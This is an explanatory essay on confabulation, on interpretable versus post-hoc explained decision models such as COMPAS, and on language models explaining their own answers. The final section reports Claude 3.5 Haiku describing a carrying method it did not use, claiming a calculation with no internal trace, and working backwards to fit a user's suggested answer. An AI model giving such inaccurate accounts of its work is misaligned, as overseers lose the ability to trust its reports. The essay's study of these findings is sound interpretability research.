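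People judge arguments less well when they like the conclusion. FORRT's *For everyday arguments prior beliefs play a larger role*, an entry in a register of replications, covers a study in which people's existing beliefs affected their ratings of everyday arguments more than the quality of the arguments did. The register lists one successful replication, in which people again preferred arguments that fitted their beliefs, but also rated good arguments above inconsistent ones, and inconsistent ones above appeals to authority. This preference for agreeable arguments complicates the argumentative theory, which depends on listeners being reasonably fair to arguments against their own views. A logic problem about atlases is a favourable test of that fairness, since few people care about the answer.

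Trying to be fair helps less with a lack of knowledge. Someone who knows nothing about memory can't tell whether a detail about the brain is relevant, however open-minded she is. Keil (2010) argues in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that scientists may have gaps in their understanding much like everyone else's, and that science succeeds partly because they learn to use what others understand. A listener can also ask someone who knows the subject, but then she is judging whom to trust rather than the explanation itself.

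### Questions that test an explanation

Suppose a café owner paints the front of her café yellow, sells more in May, and says the paint brought people in. The results above suggest several questions to ask her.

She could ask whether she would accept the same argument from a painter looking for work. People found fault with their own reasons when they believed the reasons came from someone who disagreed with them. Imagining that an argument is someone else's may not work as well as believing it, so she should probably also try hers on a business partner who opposed the paint.

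She could then explain, step by step, how the paint led to the extra money, including whether more passers-by came in or the regulars spent more. If she has never thought about this, she is like someone who rates her understanding of zips a 6 before trying to explain how they work. It also helps to ask her a question she hasn't prepared for, as Rozenblit and Keil did with the helicopter. For example, if the paint attracts passers-by, which hours should have become busier?

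If someone says the café did better because it became more popular, you can ask what that adds to the fact that it did better. If she says that yellow stimulates the brain's reward system, you can remove that sentence and see whether the rest explains the sales any less well. Both checks would have helped the people in Weisberg and colleagues' study.

If takings had fallen instead, would she have been as quick to accept that the yellow paint had put people off? If not, she may be accepting the argument because she likes the conclusion, as people do with everyday arguments.

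Finally, she can ask what would show that she is wrong. If every other café in the street also had a good May, the weather is a better explanation. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) argues that scientists can expose their own false sense of understanding by stating their predictions in advance and putting their theories into formal models. The café owner could likewise write down what she expects to happen in June before the month begins.

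A person can answer most of these questions well and still be wrong about why they made a choice. Her friend would learn more about whether the raincoat buyer chose her coat for its seams by watching what she picks from other rails. However, having told him that she cares about seams may itself affect what she picks.

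## Explanations that change later choices

The raincoat buyer told her friend that she chose the coat for its taped seams. If she now checks the seams on every coat she tries, her answer has changed how she shops, even though it was false about the first coat. Researchers have looked for this kind of change using the swaps described earlier. They give people a false record of a choice they made, usually ask them to explain it, and later ask them to choose again.

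### Choosing the same faces again

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, asked 40 people to choose one face from each of 15 pairs. Participants explained six of their choices, and the experimenter had swapped the photographs for three of these. After each explanation, participants rated both faces out of 10. They then chose from all 15 pairs again, without any swaps, and finally rated each face on its own.

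People chose their original face again 93% of the time when there had been no swap, but only 57% of the time after a swap. When they hadn't noticed the swap, they chose it 44% of the time, so more often than not they switched to the face they had rejected. But people tend to miss swaps when they don't much mind which face they get, and they might be inconsistent about those pairs anyway. The 57% is the fairer figure to compare with 93%, because the experimenter swapped pairs at random and the 57% includes the swaps people noticed.

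At the end, participants rated the face they had originally chosen 1.2 points higher than the rejected face when there had been no swap, and 0.2 points higher after a swap. The gap was smaller after a swap mostly because participants rated the rejected faces higher.

The swap also solves a problem in older research on whether choosing something makes people like it more. In the standard experiment, people rate some paintings, choose between two they rated similarly, and then rate them all again. The chosen painting's rating tends to rise. But the choice also reflects what people already liked, which their first ratings may have measured badly. Chen and Risen found the same rise when people gave both ratings *before* choosing. With a swap, the experimenter decides which face people think they chose, so their existing taste can't produce the difference.

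People also spent longer looking at the face they explained, and familiarity can make a face more attractive. Johansson and colleagues tested whether familiarity explained the effect with 40 new participants, who gave no ratings. Half did the card trick and kept to their original choice 62% of the time after a swap. The other half held one face from each pair for ten seconds, knowing whether they had chosen it. When they had held the rejected face, they kept to their original choice 78% of the time. Familiarity probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

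These experiments can't separate the effect of believing that one chose a face from the effect of explaining why, but another kind of experiment shows that the belief can be enough to change what people like. Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that the names of two holiday destinations would flash up too briefly to see, and asked them to choose one anyway. The screen showed only nonsense symbols. People later liked the destination they had supposedly chosen more than before, though they hadn't had to invent a reason for choosing it. According to *I Choose, Therefore I Like*, this happened only when they thought the choice was their own, not when they thought a computer had made it.

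It's less clear how long the change lasts. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, ran a computer version of the face task with 32 people in Singapore. About six minutes after choosing, people favoured their original choice more if they had explained the face they chose than if they had explained nothing, and less if they had explained a swapped face. When 25 of them rated the faces again about two weeks later, these differences had disappeared.

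Taya and colleagues also criticised the Lund ratings. Participants had always rated the supposedly chosen face first, so they might have given it the higher score to save effort and then stuck to that score later. This is a good objection to the ratings, but it doesn't explain the second Lund experiment, in which people switched faces without having rated anything.

### Political opinions a week later

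Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found a change in political attitudes that lasted at least a week. They asked 140 people at Lund University how far they agreed with 12 political statements. One was that all elementary school students should be offered free help with homework. Participants answered on a tablet by marking a line from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved across the midpoint. Someone who had marked 80 might see her mark at 25.

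All the participants read out each statement and said where they stood on it, and half also explained why. They could change an answer by pressing a button, and they corrected about half of the answers the researchers had altered. They answered some of the same questions on paper a few minutes later and again after about a week. The researchers repeated the experiment with 232 people and got similar results.

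The table shows how far people moved towards a false answer they had not corrected. The figures are estimates from the researchers' combined analysis of both experiments.

| What participants did with the false answer | Average movement after a few minutes | Average movement after a week |
|---|---|---|
| Said where they stood | About 20 points | About 10 points |
| Said where they stood and explained why | About 30 points | About 20 points |

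People who corrected a false answer barely changed their views. When people did not correct a false answer, their view a week later was on the opposite side of the midpoint from their original view in 41% of cases in the first experiment and 47% in the second. For answers that the tablet had not altered, the figures were 12% and 17%.

Giving reasons therefore seems to have moved people about 10 points further. But people who had to explain their answers also corrected more of the altered ones, by about 10 percentage points in each experiment, so the uncorrected answers in the two groups may have come from different sorts of people or concerned less firmly held opinions. Comparing all the altered answers, corrected or not, avoids this problem. In that comparison, explaining moved people only about 3 points further after a few minutes, which was not distinguishable from no effect in either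 experiment.

Both results could be right if asking people for reasons helps some of them notice a false answer and moves the rest further towards it. In the first experiment, people who had been less confident in their original answer did not move noticeably further. This makes it less likely that the explainers moved simply because they cared less.

Among people who accepted the false answer, how long they spent explaining it made no detectable difference to how far they moved. So extra reasons don't seem to make people more convinced. One reason may be enough, or explaining an answer may just make it easier to remember. To find out, researchers could have a third group spend as long on the false answer without defending it, for example by summarising the statement.

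Strandberg and colleagues suggest that participants work out their opinions partly from what they believe they said before. Someone who marked 80 but was shown 25 as her answer has two pieces of evidence about her view, her memory and the mark on the screen. If she trusts them equally, she will settle halfway, at about 52. The average movement after a few minutes was roughly this large. Strandberg and colleagues think this is a reasonable response to misleading evidence, and that explaining the answer adds more evidence.

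### Changes that did not spread

A change in one answer doesn't always affect related ones. For *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), Strandberg, Olson and colleagues asked people in New York, six weeks before the 2016 election, to compare Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump on 12 traits, such as courage and experience. For 69 of them, an experimenter secretly swapped the form for one with many of the answers moved closer to the middle. He then told them that most of their answers were "open-minded" and asked why. Of these participants, 94% justified this, one by saying that he didn't really stand for either candidate.

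Minutes later, the people whose forms had been altered rated how competent each candidate would be as a leader. Their ratings of the two candidates differed by an average of 53 points, compared with 48 among people with unaltered forms, and this difference could easily be due to chance. They had defended a moderate position but had not become more moderate on this question. The researchers did not ask them to rate the 12 traits again, so those opinions may have changed.

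Studies of voting intentions also disagree. The same laboratory had found in Sweden that altering people's answers about policies shifted how they intended to vote, but a study in Argentina did not find this effect.

### Whether people had noticed

In the eye-tracking study described earlier, the pupils of people who kept quiet about a swap showed little sign of surprise, which suggests that such people have usually not noticed it. Johansson and colleagues thought this also counted against cognitive dissonance as an explanation for the change. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, which people may relieve by changing one of them.

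*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports two experiments in Tübingen that found the opposite. People's pupils widened after swaps whether or not they reported them, and some people said afterwards that they had noticed swaps but not mentioned them. The paper calls this conclusive evidence that people detect swaps and don't report them. That seems too strong, because a pupil might respond to an unexpected picture before the person realises anything is wrong. In the first experiment, only 11 people provided data on swaps that they reported neither at the time nor later. Still, the earlier pupil results no longer settle whether people detect the swaps they don't report.

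If many silent participants had noticed, one would have to explain why their preferences changed so much more than those of people who spoke up. Perhaps speaking up protects a person's original preference, or perhaps the silent participants had already changed their minds.

### Learning from one's own behaviour

The argumentative theory can accommodate these results. Mercier and Sperber expect people to find reasons for whatever they take to be their own view, and someone who hears only her own side may become more convinced. On their theory, a change in her later choices is a side effect of producing arguments. Other writers think such changes are closer to being the purpose of giving reasons.

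In *Rationalization is rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman called rationalization a useful fiction and proposed that people learn by inventing reasons for what they have done. Habits, instincts and social norms often guide people well, but not in a form they can reason with. Suppose a man always drives home by the longer road. He formed the habit because the shorter road kept making him late, but he has forgotten this. When a passenger asks why he goes that way, he says there is less traffic. His answer is false as an explanation of that evening's drive, because he took the road out of habit. But the longer road does have less traffic, and he can use that fact when a colleague asks him where to live.

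If he is right, people should learn from rationalizing even when nobody is listening. They should learn more from a habit built on long experience than from an act they know was random. What they learn should also improve other decisions. The argumentative theory doesn't predict any of this.

The experiments with swaps and invisible holiday destinations support part of Cushman's account, since people adopted preferences that fitted what they thought they had done. These experiments can't show that this is useful, because the experimenters made the supposed choices false or meaningless. The New York result is mildly discouraging, because the voters' newly claimed moderation did not carry over to a related judgment. A better test would reward people until they formed a sensible habit they couldn't describe, ask half of them to explain it, and see which half did better on a new task that depended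 on the same facts.

Several commentators on Cushman's article doubted that rationalizing benefits people by giving them better information. Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka objected that it sometimes helps people decide by making their beliefs less accurate. They thought its main advantage was to make people more predictable, and so more attractive to cooperate with.

Cushman's theory answers part of this. He held that people extract useful desires as well as true beliefs when they rationalize, and a desire can be useful without accurately describing anything. Rationalizing could also make people more predictable. But his theory requires the habits and norms behind people's actions to be good guides on the whole. Someone who rationalizes a prejudice will extract a false belief and may reason from it for years.

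### Reasons as commitments

The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Tadeusz Zawidzki hold that people's statements about their own minds help to regulate what they do. A woman who says she left a party early because she values her sleep has told her friends what to expect. If she stays out until three the following week, they may tease her about it, which gives her some reason to go home. Her explanation may have been false about the first party and become true of the next one. (The same view comes up in disputes over whether machines should have to give reasons for their decisions.)

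This view predicts that explanations change behaviour most when the people who heard them will see what the speaker does next. Her conduct might change even if her private preferences don't. The argumentative theory predicts this less strongly. A speaker who wants to seem reasonable has some motive to be consistent, but Mercier and Sperber don't treat regulating her later conduct as a main purpose of reasoning.

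The Swedish survey experiments don't test this well. Both groups stated their positions aloud, so both had made some commitment, and nobody held them to it afterwards. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that public commitment may explain part of the extra movement among people who gave reasons, and propose varying how much participants feel committed to their audience. Researchers could also test whether people who care more about consistency change more after a swap. Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *The right face at the wrong place*, note that nobody has studied this.

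The New York voters don't fit a simple version of the view. They told an experimenter how open-minded they were and then rated the candidates as far apart as other people did. But open-mindedness is a vague reason that commits people to little, so they may have seen no conflict between being open-minded and thinking one candidate far more competent.

### What confabulation costs and brings

In *Stranger than Fiction* (2018), the philosopher Lisa Bortolotti asks what people lose and gain by confabulating. One cost is that a badly grounded explanation leads to other badly grounded beliefs. A shopper who thinks she picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings may conclude that she is a good judge of stockings.

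But the shopper doesn't have the information to answer accurately, so her alternative is usually to say that she doesn't know. Bortolotti argues that offering a reason helps people see themselves as competent and coherent. An accurate explanation, such as "I took it because it was on the right", might not do this as well.

This suggests that people who have to leave a choice unexplained should feel less competent than people who give a reason, even a false one. The argumentative theory doesn't predict this for someone with no audience to impress. None of the experiments above measured how people felt about themselves, so they don't show this benefit. The Swedish surveys do show something like the downside, because a week later some people's answers still leaned towards an opinion they had expressed only after a tablet attributed it to them.

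### A hiring decision

Suppose Karen manages a hotel and interviews Tom and Priya for a job at reception. She hires Tom. When the owner asks why, she says he has more experience handling complaints, four years to Priya's three. In fact, she chose him because they had a pleasant chat about sailing. If Priya had been the one who sailed, Karen would have hired her and said it was because she speaks Spanish.

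The owner writes down Karen's criterion. Six months later, Karen interviews Dan, who sails and has one year of experience with complaints, and Mei, who doesn't sail and has six. She prefers Dan, but the owner reminds her what she said last time, and she hires Mei. Experience with complaints didn't decide Karen's first choice, but it did decide this one, because she would have hired Dan if he had had the six years and Mei the one.

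If Karen chose Mei only because the owner was holding her to her word, she may go back to hiring sailors when he stops checking. If she has come to believe that this experience matters, as Cushman's theory would suggest, she should look for it without being reminded, and perhaps also when choosing a shift leader. According to the argumentative theory, the conversation about Tom was the owner's best chance to improve the decision. He could have objected that one extra year hardly matters and made her find a better reason or reconsider Priya.

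Holding Karen to her criterion helps the hotel if experience with complaints makes people better receptionists. If it doesn't, she will turn away good applicants because of a rule she invented to explain a choice influenced by a chat about boats. She also doesn't know that shared hobbies influence her, so she may choose by them the next time two applicants have equal experience. And if the owner lets her define the criterion loosely, she can count skippering a boat as experience with complaints.

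Karen's choice in the second round fitted her stated criterion, so someone who looked only at that round might wrongly conclude that she had told the truth about Tom. The owner could better check what she said about Tom by looking at the people she hired before anyone asked her for a reason.

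## A recidivism score, interpretable or explained after the fact

The hotel owner has to work out from Karen's past hires how she chose between applicants. If a computer model had chosen instead, he might be able to read how it worked, as long as it was simple enough to follow and its maker let him see it. Courts in the United States use computer models to estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. One of the best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), which judges consult about bail and parole. The company that owns it keeps the formula secret, so a defendant with a high score can't check how it was calculated.

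### Three rules for predicting an arrest

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, compared COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information about a person, with a short list of rules. You read the list from the top and apply the first rule that fits.

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
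3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Suppose Ben is 22 and has two prior offences. He is too old for the first rule but meets the second, so the prediction is arrest. His lawyer can see that it would have been different if he were 24 or had only one prior offence. She can also see, and object, that a 19-year-old man with no record gets a prediction of arrest while a woman of the same age with no record does not. Rules that people can follow may still be unfair, but their fairness is easier to argue about.

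Rudin reports that the rules and COMPAS were about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida, and made each kind of mistake at similar rates. They could still disagree about Ben. Suppose each is right about 650 of 1,000 defendants. If they are wrong about entirely different people, they disagree about 700. So the rules could replace COMPAS, but they can't explain anyone's COMPAS score.

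The rules look like something an experienced clerk might have made up, but a program called CORELS found them in the data. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the amount of accuracy its user would give up to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, the best list includes an extra rule only if that rule prevents at least 10 mistakes in every 1,000 cases. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

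A short list also makes clerical mistakes less likely, and Rudin says such mistakes have sometimes decided whether a defendant got bail. Suppose each entry on a form has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one mistake among 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. For the three facts that the rules need, it is about 3%. Many mistakes would not change the score. Ben can also check three facts in a few seconds.

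Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated for anyone to follow from models that are secret. COMPAS seems to be only secret, since its documentation suggests that people could follow it if they could see it. The obvious remedy is for the company to publish it. Explaining a model after the fact makes more sense when even its makers can't follow it.

### What a post-hoc method would report

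A common way to explain an opaque model is to build a simpler one that imitates it. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models* describes a popular method of this kind called LIME. LIME creates similar cases by changing details of the one in question and records the opaque model's predictions for them. It then fits a linear model to those predictions, giving each factor a fixed weight.

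Suppose we apply such a method to the three rules as if we didn't know them. Changing Ben's age to 24 switches the prediction to no arrest, and so does removing one of his prior offences. The method would therefore correctly report that his age and his record both counted against him.

But a fixed weight for each factor doesn't describe how the rules work. If Ben were 20, his record wouldn't matter, and if he had four prior offences, his age wouldn't matter. A lawyer who used the explanation of Ben's case to advise a 20-year-old client might wrongly tell him that his clean record would help.

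An explanation can also fit every decision without naming any of their causes. In a talk the institute describes, Boris Babic gives the example of a judge who denies a prisoner parole and a court clerk who says it was because the prisoner wore an orange shirt. If every prisoner wears orange, the clerk's explanation fits every refusal the judge makes.

Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model in which race mattered even after allowing for age and criminal history, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear. Suppose its scores rise very steeply for the youngest defendants, and a larger share of those defendants are black. A linear model can't reproduce the steep rise using age alone, so it may give some weight to race even if COMPAS never uses it.

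That is a good reason to doubt ProPublica's inference, but it doesn't show that COMPAS ignores race, and nobody outside the company can check whether it does. A score that doesn't use race could still make more mistakes about one group than another, so a court would have to look at the mistakes as well as the formula to find out.

Rudin suggests that researchers call these imitations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of "explanations". This would help, because a lawyer who reads about a "trend" for younger people to get higher scores is less likely to think she has learned how the score works.

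### Different meanings of "interpretable"

Researchers don't agree on terminology. Rudin says no single definition of interpretability suits every field, but that an interpretable model usually has a restricted form that makes it useful to someone or fits what experts know. For example, a designer might require that more prior offences never lower the predicted risk. She uses "explanation" to mean a separate model that imitates an opaque one.

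Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses "interpretability" both for models that are transparent and for models that can only be explained afterwards. Lipton also separates several kinds of transparency. A person may be able to work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time, understand what each part of it means, or understand the procedure that trained the model. With 10,000 rules instead of three, Ben's lawyer could still understand each rule but could no longer keep the whole list in mind. Lipton denies that rule lists are inherently interpretable, because a very long one could be harder to follow than a small neural network.

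Broniatowski's 2021 report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, almost reverses Rudin's usage. In his example, when a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel, while the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

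| | Interpretability | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rudin | The model has a restricted form that people can use or check | A second model imitates an opaque one |
| Lipton | The model is transparent, or someone can give an informative account of it afterwards | An account given afterwards, which is one form of interpretability |
| Broniatowski | People can tell what the output means for their decision | An accurate description of how the model produced the output |

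If a clerk tells Ben that the second rule fits him because he is 22 and has two prior offences, Rudin would say the clerk is reading an interpretable model, while Broniatowski would say the clerk is giving an explanation. Broniatowski would use "interpretation" for something more like telling the judge that Ben is enough of a risk to need supervision.

Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, note that many researchers use "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably. They also argue that opacity is a matter of degree and depends on the observer, since a programmer may easily follow something that baffles a defendant. Rudin's distinction is the most useful for judging whether an explanation is accurate. Here, a model is interpretable if a person can follow how it works, and explainable if someone can give an understandable account of its output, even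 if the account is inaccurate.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a second NIST report (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), includes more than understandability in its requirements for an explainable system. The system should give reasons or evidence in a form its audience understands, and these should correctly reflect how it reached its output. It should also operate only where its designers intended and when it is confident enough. The report distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision. If Ben is never arrested again, the prediction about him was wrong, but the clerk's explanation of it was still accurate.

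### How many explanations are wrong

Rudin writes that explanations "must be wrong." If an explanation perfectly matched what the original model computes, she argues, it would be the same model, and nobody would need the original.

Suppose an explanatory model matches an opaque score for 900 of 1,000 defendants. For the other 100, it explains a decision that the score did not produce. The score might rate a defendant high risk while the model's explanation supports a low rating. Rudin concludes that if a court can't tell which explanations are wrong, it can't trust any of them, or the score.

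The court has both predictions, so it can identify the 100 disagreements and could withhold the explanation in those cases. The other 900 are harder to check. Both models predict that Ben will be arrested, but perhaps on different grounds, as with the judge and the clerk. We can therefore infer from the rate of agreement that at least 100 explanations are wrong, but all 1,000 could be.

However, Rudin's general claim is too strong, because an explanation of one decision can be accurate and much shorter than the model. In her own example, a lender refuses a loan to anyone who meets any one of a long list of conditions. One condition might be a recent missed payment together with a high percentage of accounts in arrears. The lender can explain the refusal to an applicant who meets that condition by showing them just that condition, even if the list has hundreds of others.

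Some explanations of opaque models can be accurate too. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with $1,000 less debt. The bank can check this by changing the debt on her application and running the model again. Rudin objects mainly that this kind of explanation may not be useful. One applicant may find it easier to pay off $5,000 and increase her savings by half, while another would rather find a job that pays $500 more a week, and the bank doesn't know which to suggest. This is a fair point, but an explanation can be true without being useful as advice. If Ben hears that the model would have predicted no arrest with one fewer prior offence, he has learned something about the model, even though he can't undo the offence.

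### Tasks without a simple model

If an equally accurate interpretable model always existed, there would be little reason to use anything else. Rudin's best evidence that such a model often exists comes from data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences. In her work predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Her team gained more by using the models to find and correct problems in the data. The organisers of a 2018 credit-scoring competition asked for a black box with an explanation. One team won a prize with an interpretable model instead, and Rudin reports no difference in performance between the two approaches.

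She suggests that this might be common because limited data often allows many different models to do about equally well. The more of them there are, the more likely it is that at least one is simple. This is a good reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that there is one.

Photographs and recordings are harder to classify with a few simple rules. Finale Doshi-Velez, who spoke alongside Babic, pointed out that a doctor may be able to make a diagnosis from a few separate criteria, but recognising something in an image depends on complicated relations within the data. A single dot in a photograph means almost nothing, so a short list of rules about dots won't identify a bird.

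Researchers often explain an image model's answer with a map that highlights the parts of the picture that affected it. Rudin shows two such maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look almost the same. Someone who saw only the first map might think the model had recognised the dog for sensible reasons.

Rudin describes an alternative from her research group, a network that compares parts of a new photograph with parts of its training photographs and adds up the similarities. It might identify a clay-colored sparrow because the head, throat and feathers resemble those of sparrows in the training set. So far, these networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary ones the group built them from. The network uses these comparisons to produce its answer, rather than adding them afterwards as an explanation. But a viewer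 sees only that the network matched one head with another, not why it treated them as similar, so the network is harder to follow than the three rules.

Nobody has found a short list of rules for writing or translating text that works as well as a large language model. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that explanations of such models lose more detail as the models grow, because people can take in only so much information.

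There is good evidence that simple models can predict arrests and missed loan payments as well as complicated ones, but not that they can do as well at everything. Rudin accepts that some high-stakes task may need a black box, though in 2018 she said she hadn't found such a task in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. She therefore proposes a rule for certain high-stakes decisions that would forbid a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

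Lipton worries about the opposite mistake, where hospitals insist on transparent models to win doctors' trust and give up accuracy that would have helped patients. Babic makes a related point about medicines, which people take without knowing how they work because they trust the regulators who check them. Good tests can justify using an opaque model in the same way. But test results don't explain why Ben in particular got a high score, and in the case of COMPAS, the court apparently wouldn't have to give up any accuracy to be able to tell him.

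### People as the benchmark

Ben might not learn much more from a judge who decided without a score. Lipton says that people have none of the kinds of transparency listed above, and that we can call them interpretable only because they explain themselves afterwards. Lipton adds that people may decide by one process and explain by another. Colleges and employers have said they chose people for qualities such as "leadership" when they were discriminating by race or sex.

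Lipton describes a system with the same separation, in which one model learns to choose actions and a second learns to put the strategy into words by imitating human players' explanations. The second model may sound convincing simply because it has learned what people tend to say. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain themselves by drawing on shared ideas about what is plausible.

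Phillips and colleagues applied their four principles to people and concluded that people's explanations of their judgments are "largely unreliable". Their evidence included the card trick and studies in which people were wrong about which facial features they used to recognise someone. They also found that putting a judgment into words can make it worse. For example, people are usually bad at saying whether someone is lying, but can do better on tests that don't ask them to decide outright. People did somewhat better on the last principle, since they often know when they have made a mistake without being told.

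The renters whom Morris and colleagues later studied were fairly accurate about how much each feature of a home had mattered to them, so "largely unreliable" is too sweeping. A judge who weighs a defendant's age, record and current charge may be as accurate about how much each of these mattered to her. If the defendant's posture also sways her, she may know as little about that influence as Karen did about the sailing.

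### The double-standard dispute

If people are often wrong about their reasons, it may seem unfair to demand more of machines, as John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They worry that critics hold automated decisions to an "unrealistically high standard", possibly because the critics overestimate how transparent people are. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues similarly think that unexplained decisions bother people more when an algorithm makes them, because people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (described by Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society).

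*Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, by Hill, restates Zerilli and colleagues' argument as two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.

The evidence doesn't establish the first premise in general. It shows that people are often wrong about their reasons, but a person can sometimes explain a decision better than a post-hoc method explains a model. The second premise is also doubtful. If a doctor and a new scanner both miss a fifth of tumours, patients can reasonably ask for a better scanner, especially if somebody already makes one. Courts are in a similar position, since the three rules are open to anyone and about as accurate as COMPAS. It is therefore not unrealistic to ask for a transparent way to predict arrests, even if judges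 can't accurately explain their own decisions.

Some philosophers defend a stricter standard for algorithms in certain situations, such as when a technical fault makes a machine misbehave. If an automated car brakes hard on an empty road, "it mistook a shadow for a pedestrian" might satisfy a passenger, but an engineer needs to know which part of the design caused the mistake. Software also lacks the right to privacy that limits how far a court may pry into a judge's mind. And a fault in a score can affect more people than a fault in one judge's thinking, because it affects defendants in every court that uses the score. These are strong reasons to give engineers and auditors full access, but they don't show that every defendant needs the same technical detail.

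Another defence of human decision-makers is that giving a reason can commit them to acting on it, as it did when Karen hired Mei. Explaining an opaque model after the fact doesn't have this effect, because the explanatory model doesn't change the one that makes the decisions.

This is a real difference, but it helps later applicants such as Mei more than Priya, whom Karen had already rejected. It may be a reason to prefer a judge to a black box, but not to an interpretable model, which is consistent without anyone having to enforce it. If the court uses the three rules again next week, every 22-year-old with two prior offences will get the same prediction as Ben.

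An article on Verfassungsblog argues on legal grounds that when public agencies use AI to help make decisions, they should meet the same standard of explanation that already applies to human officials, not a higher one. The agency then remains fully responsible for each decision, however it was reached, and people can question the agency about it in ordinary language.

This gives people someone to argue with, but an official can explain her decision properly only if she knows what information the software used. According to Rudin, COMPAS scores don't include the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to weigh that separately, but Rudin suspects many don't know this. A judge who assumes the score includes it may sincerely tell Ben that she considered how minor his offence was, even though it played no part in the score or her decision.

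Researchers could compare judges with post-hoc methods. They could ask judges to decide 100 written bail cases and then say how much each fact had mattered, as Morris and colleagues did with renters. They could also apply a post-hoc method to a complicated model whose workings they know, and compare the weights the method reports with the model's real ones. The judges might well do better on some kinds of case and worse on others. A court would learn more from those differences than from a general comparison of how transparent people and machines are.

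## Language models asked to explain their own answers

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can answer a question and then explain its answer in English, so researchers can test its explanations much as they test people's. They can also examine its internal computations while it works. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes what Anthropic's researchers saw when their model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59.

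### How a model added 36 and 59

The model worked along two paths at once. One estimated the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a total near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

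When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced the model's calculation again in this conversation and found the same two paths as before.

The description is partly right, since the model did use the 6 and the 9 to get a 5. But the researchers found nothing that corresponded to carrying the 1. The model instead used its estimate of the total to get the tens digit.

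Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums internally without such guidance and developed its own methods. If so, the model explains itself much as Nisbett and Wilson thought people do. Anyone asked to guess how the model added would probably have described the schoolbook method too.

The comparison with human confabulation isn't exact, because people who confabulate are sincere and nobody has shown that a model can be sincere about how it adds. The more useful difference is that researchers can check the model's account directly. They could change one step in the model and see what happened, whereas researchers in the stockings study had to infer the influence of position from many shoppers' choices.

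In an academic citation, the model had to give the year of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. It used the same 6-plus-9 step to add 36 to 1959 and get 1995. When the researchers replaced that step with the one for 9 plus 9, the model gave 1998 instead.

Even on short questions, however, the researchers' tools capture only a fraction of what the model computes, and some of what they show may come from the tools themselves. The model might therefore have done some carrying that the tools missed. There is stronger evidence that it used the two paths than that it used nothing else.

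The model's explanations were sometimes accurate. When it wrote out how it found the square root of 0.64, it mentioned the square root of 64, and the researchers could see that step inside the model. It couldn't work out the cosine of a large number, but wrote that it had done a calculation, and the researchers found no trace of it. In another version of the problem, the model had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the result was 4. The model worked backwards from the 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8.

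### Models with known preferences

For most answers, nobody has traced what happened inside the model. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues got around this by giving models preferences the researchers had chosen, then asking the models to describe them.

The researchers invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight from −100 to +100. Macbeth was therefore as likely to want a small flat with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings. The researchers trained two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing the models the weights.

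The models then made 50 new choices for each character. The weights that best fitted these choices correlated at .84 and .87 with those the researchers had picked, so the models had largely learned the preferences. In separate conversations, where the models couldn't see their earlier choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The table shows how well these reports correlated with the fitted weights.

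| Reports | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| From the original models, which had not seen the characters' choices | .10 | −.01 |
| From models trained on the choices | .54 | .50 |
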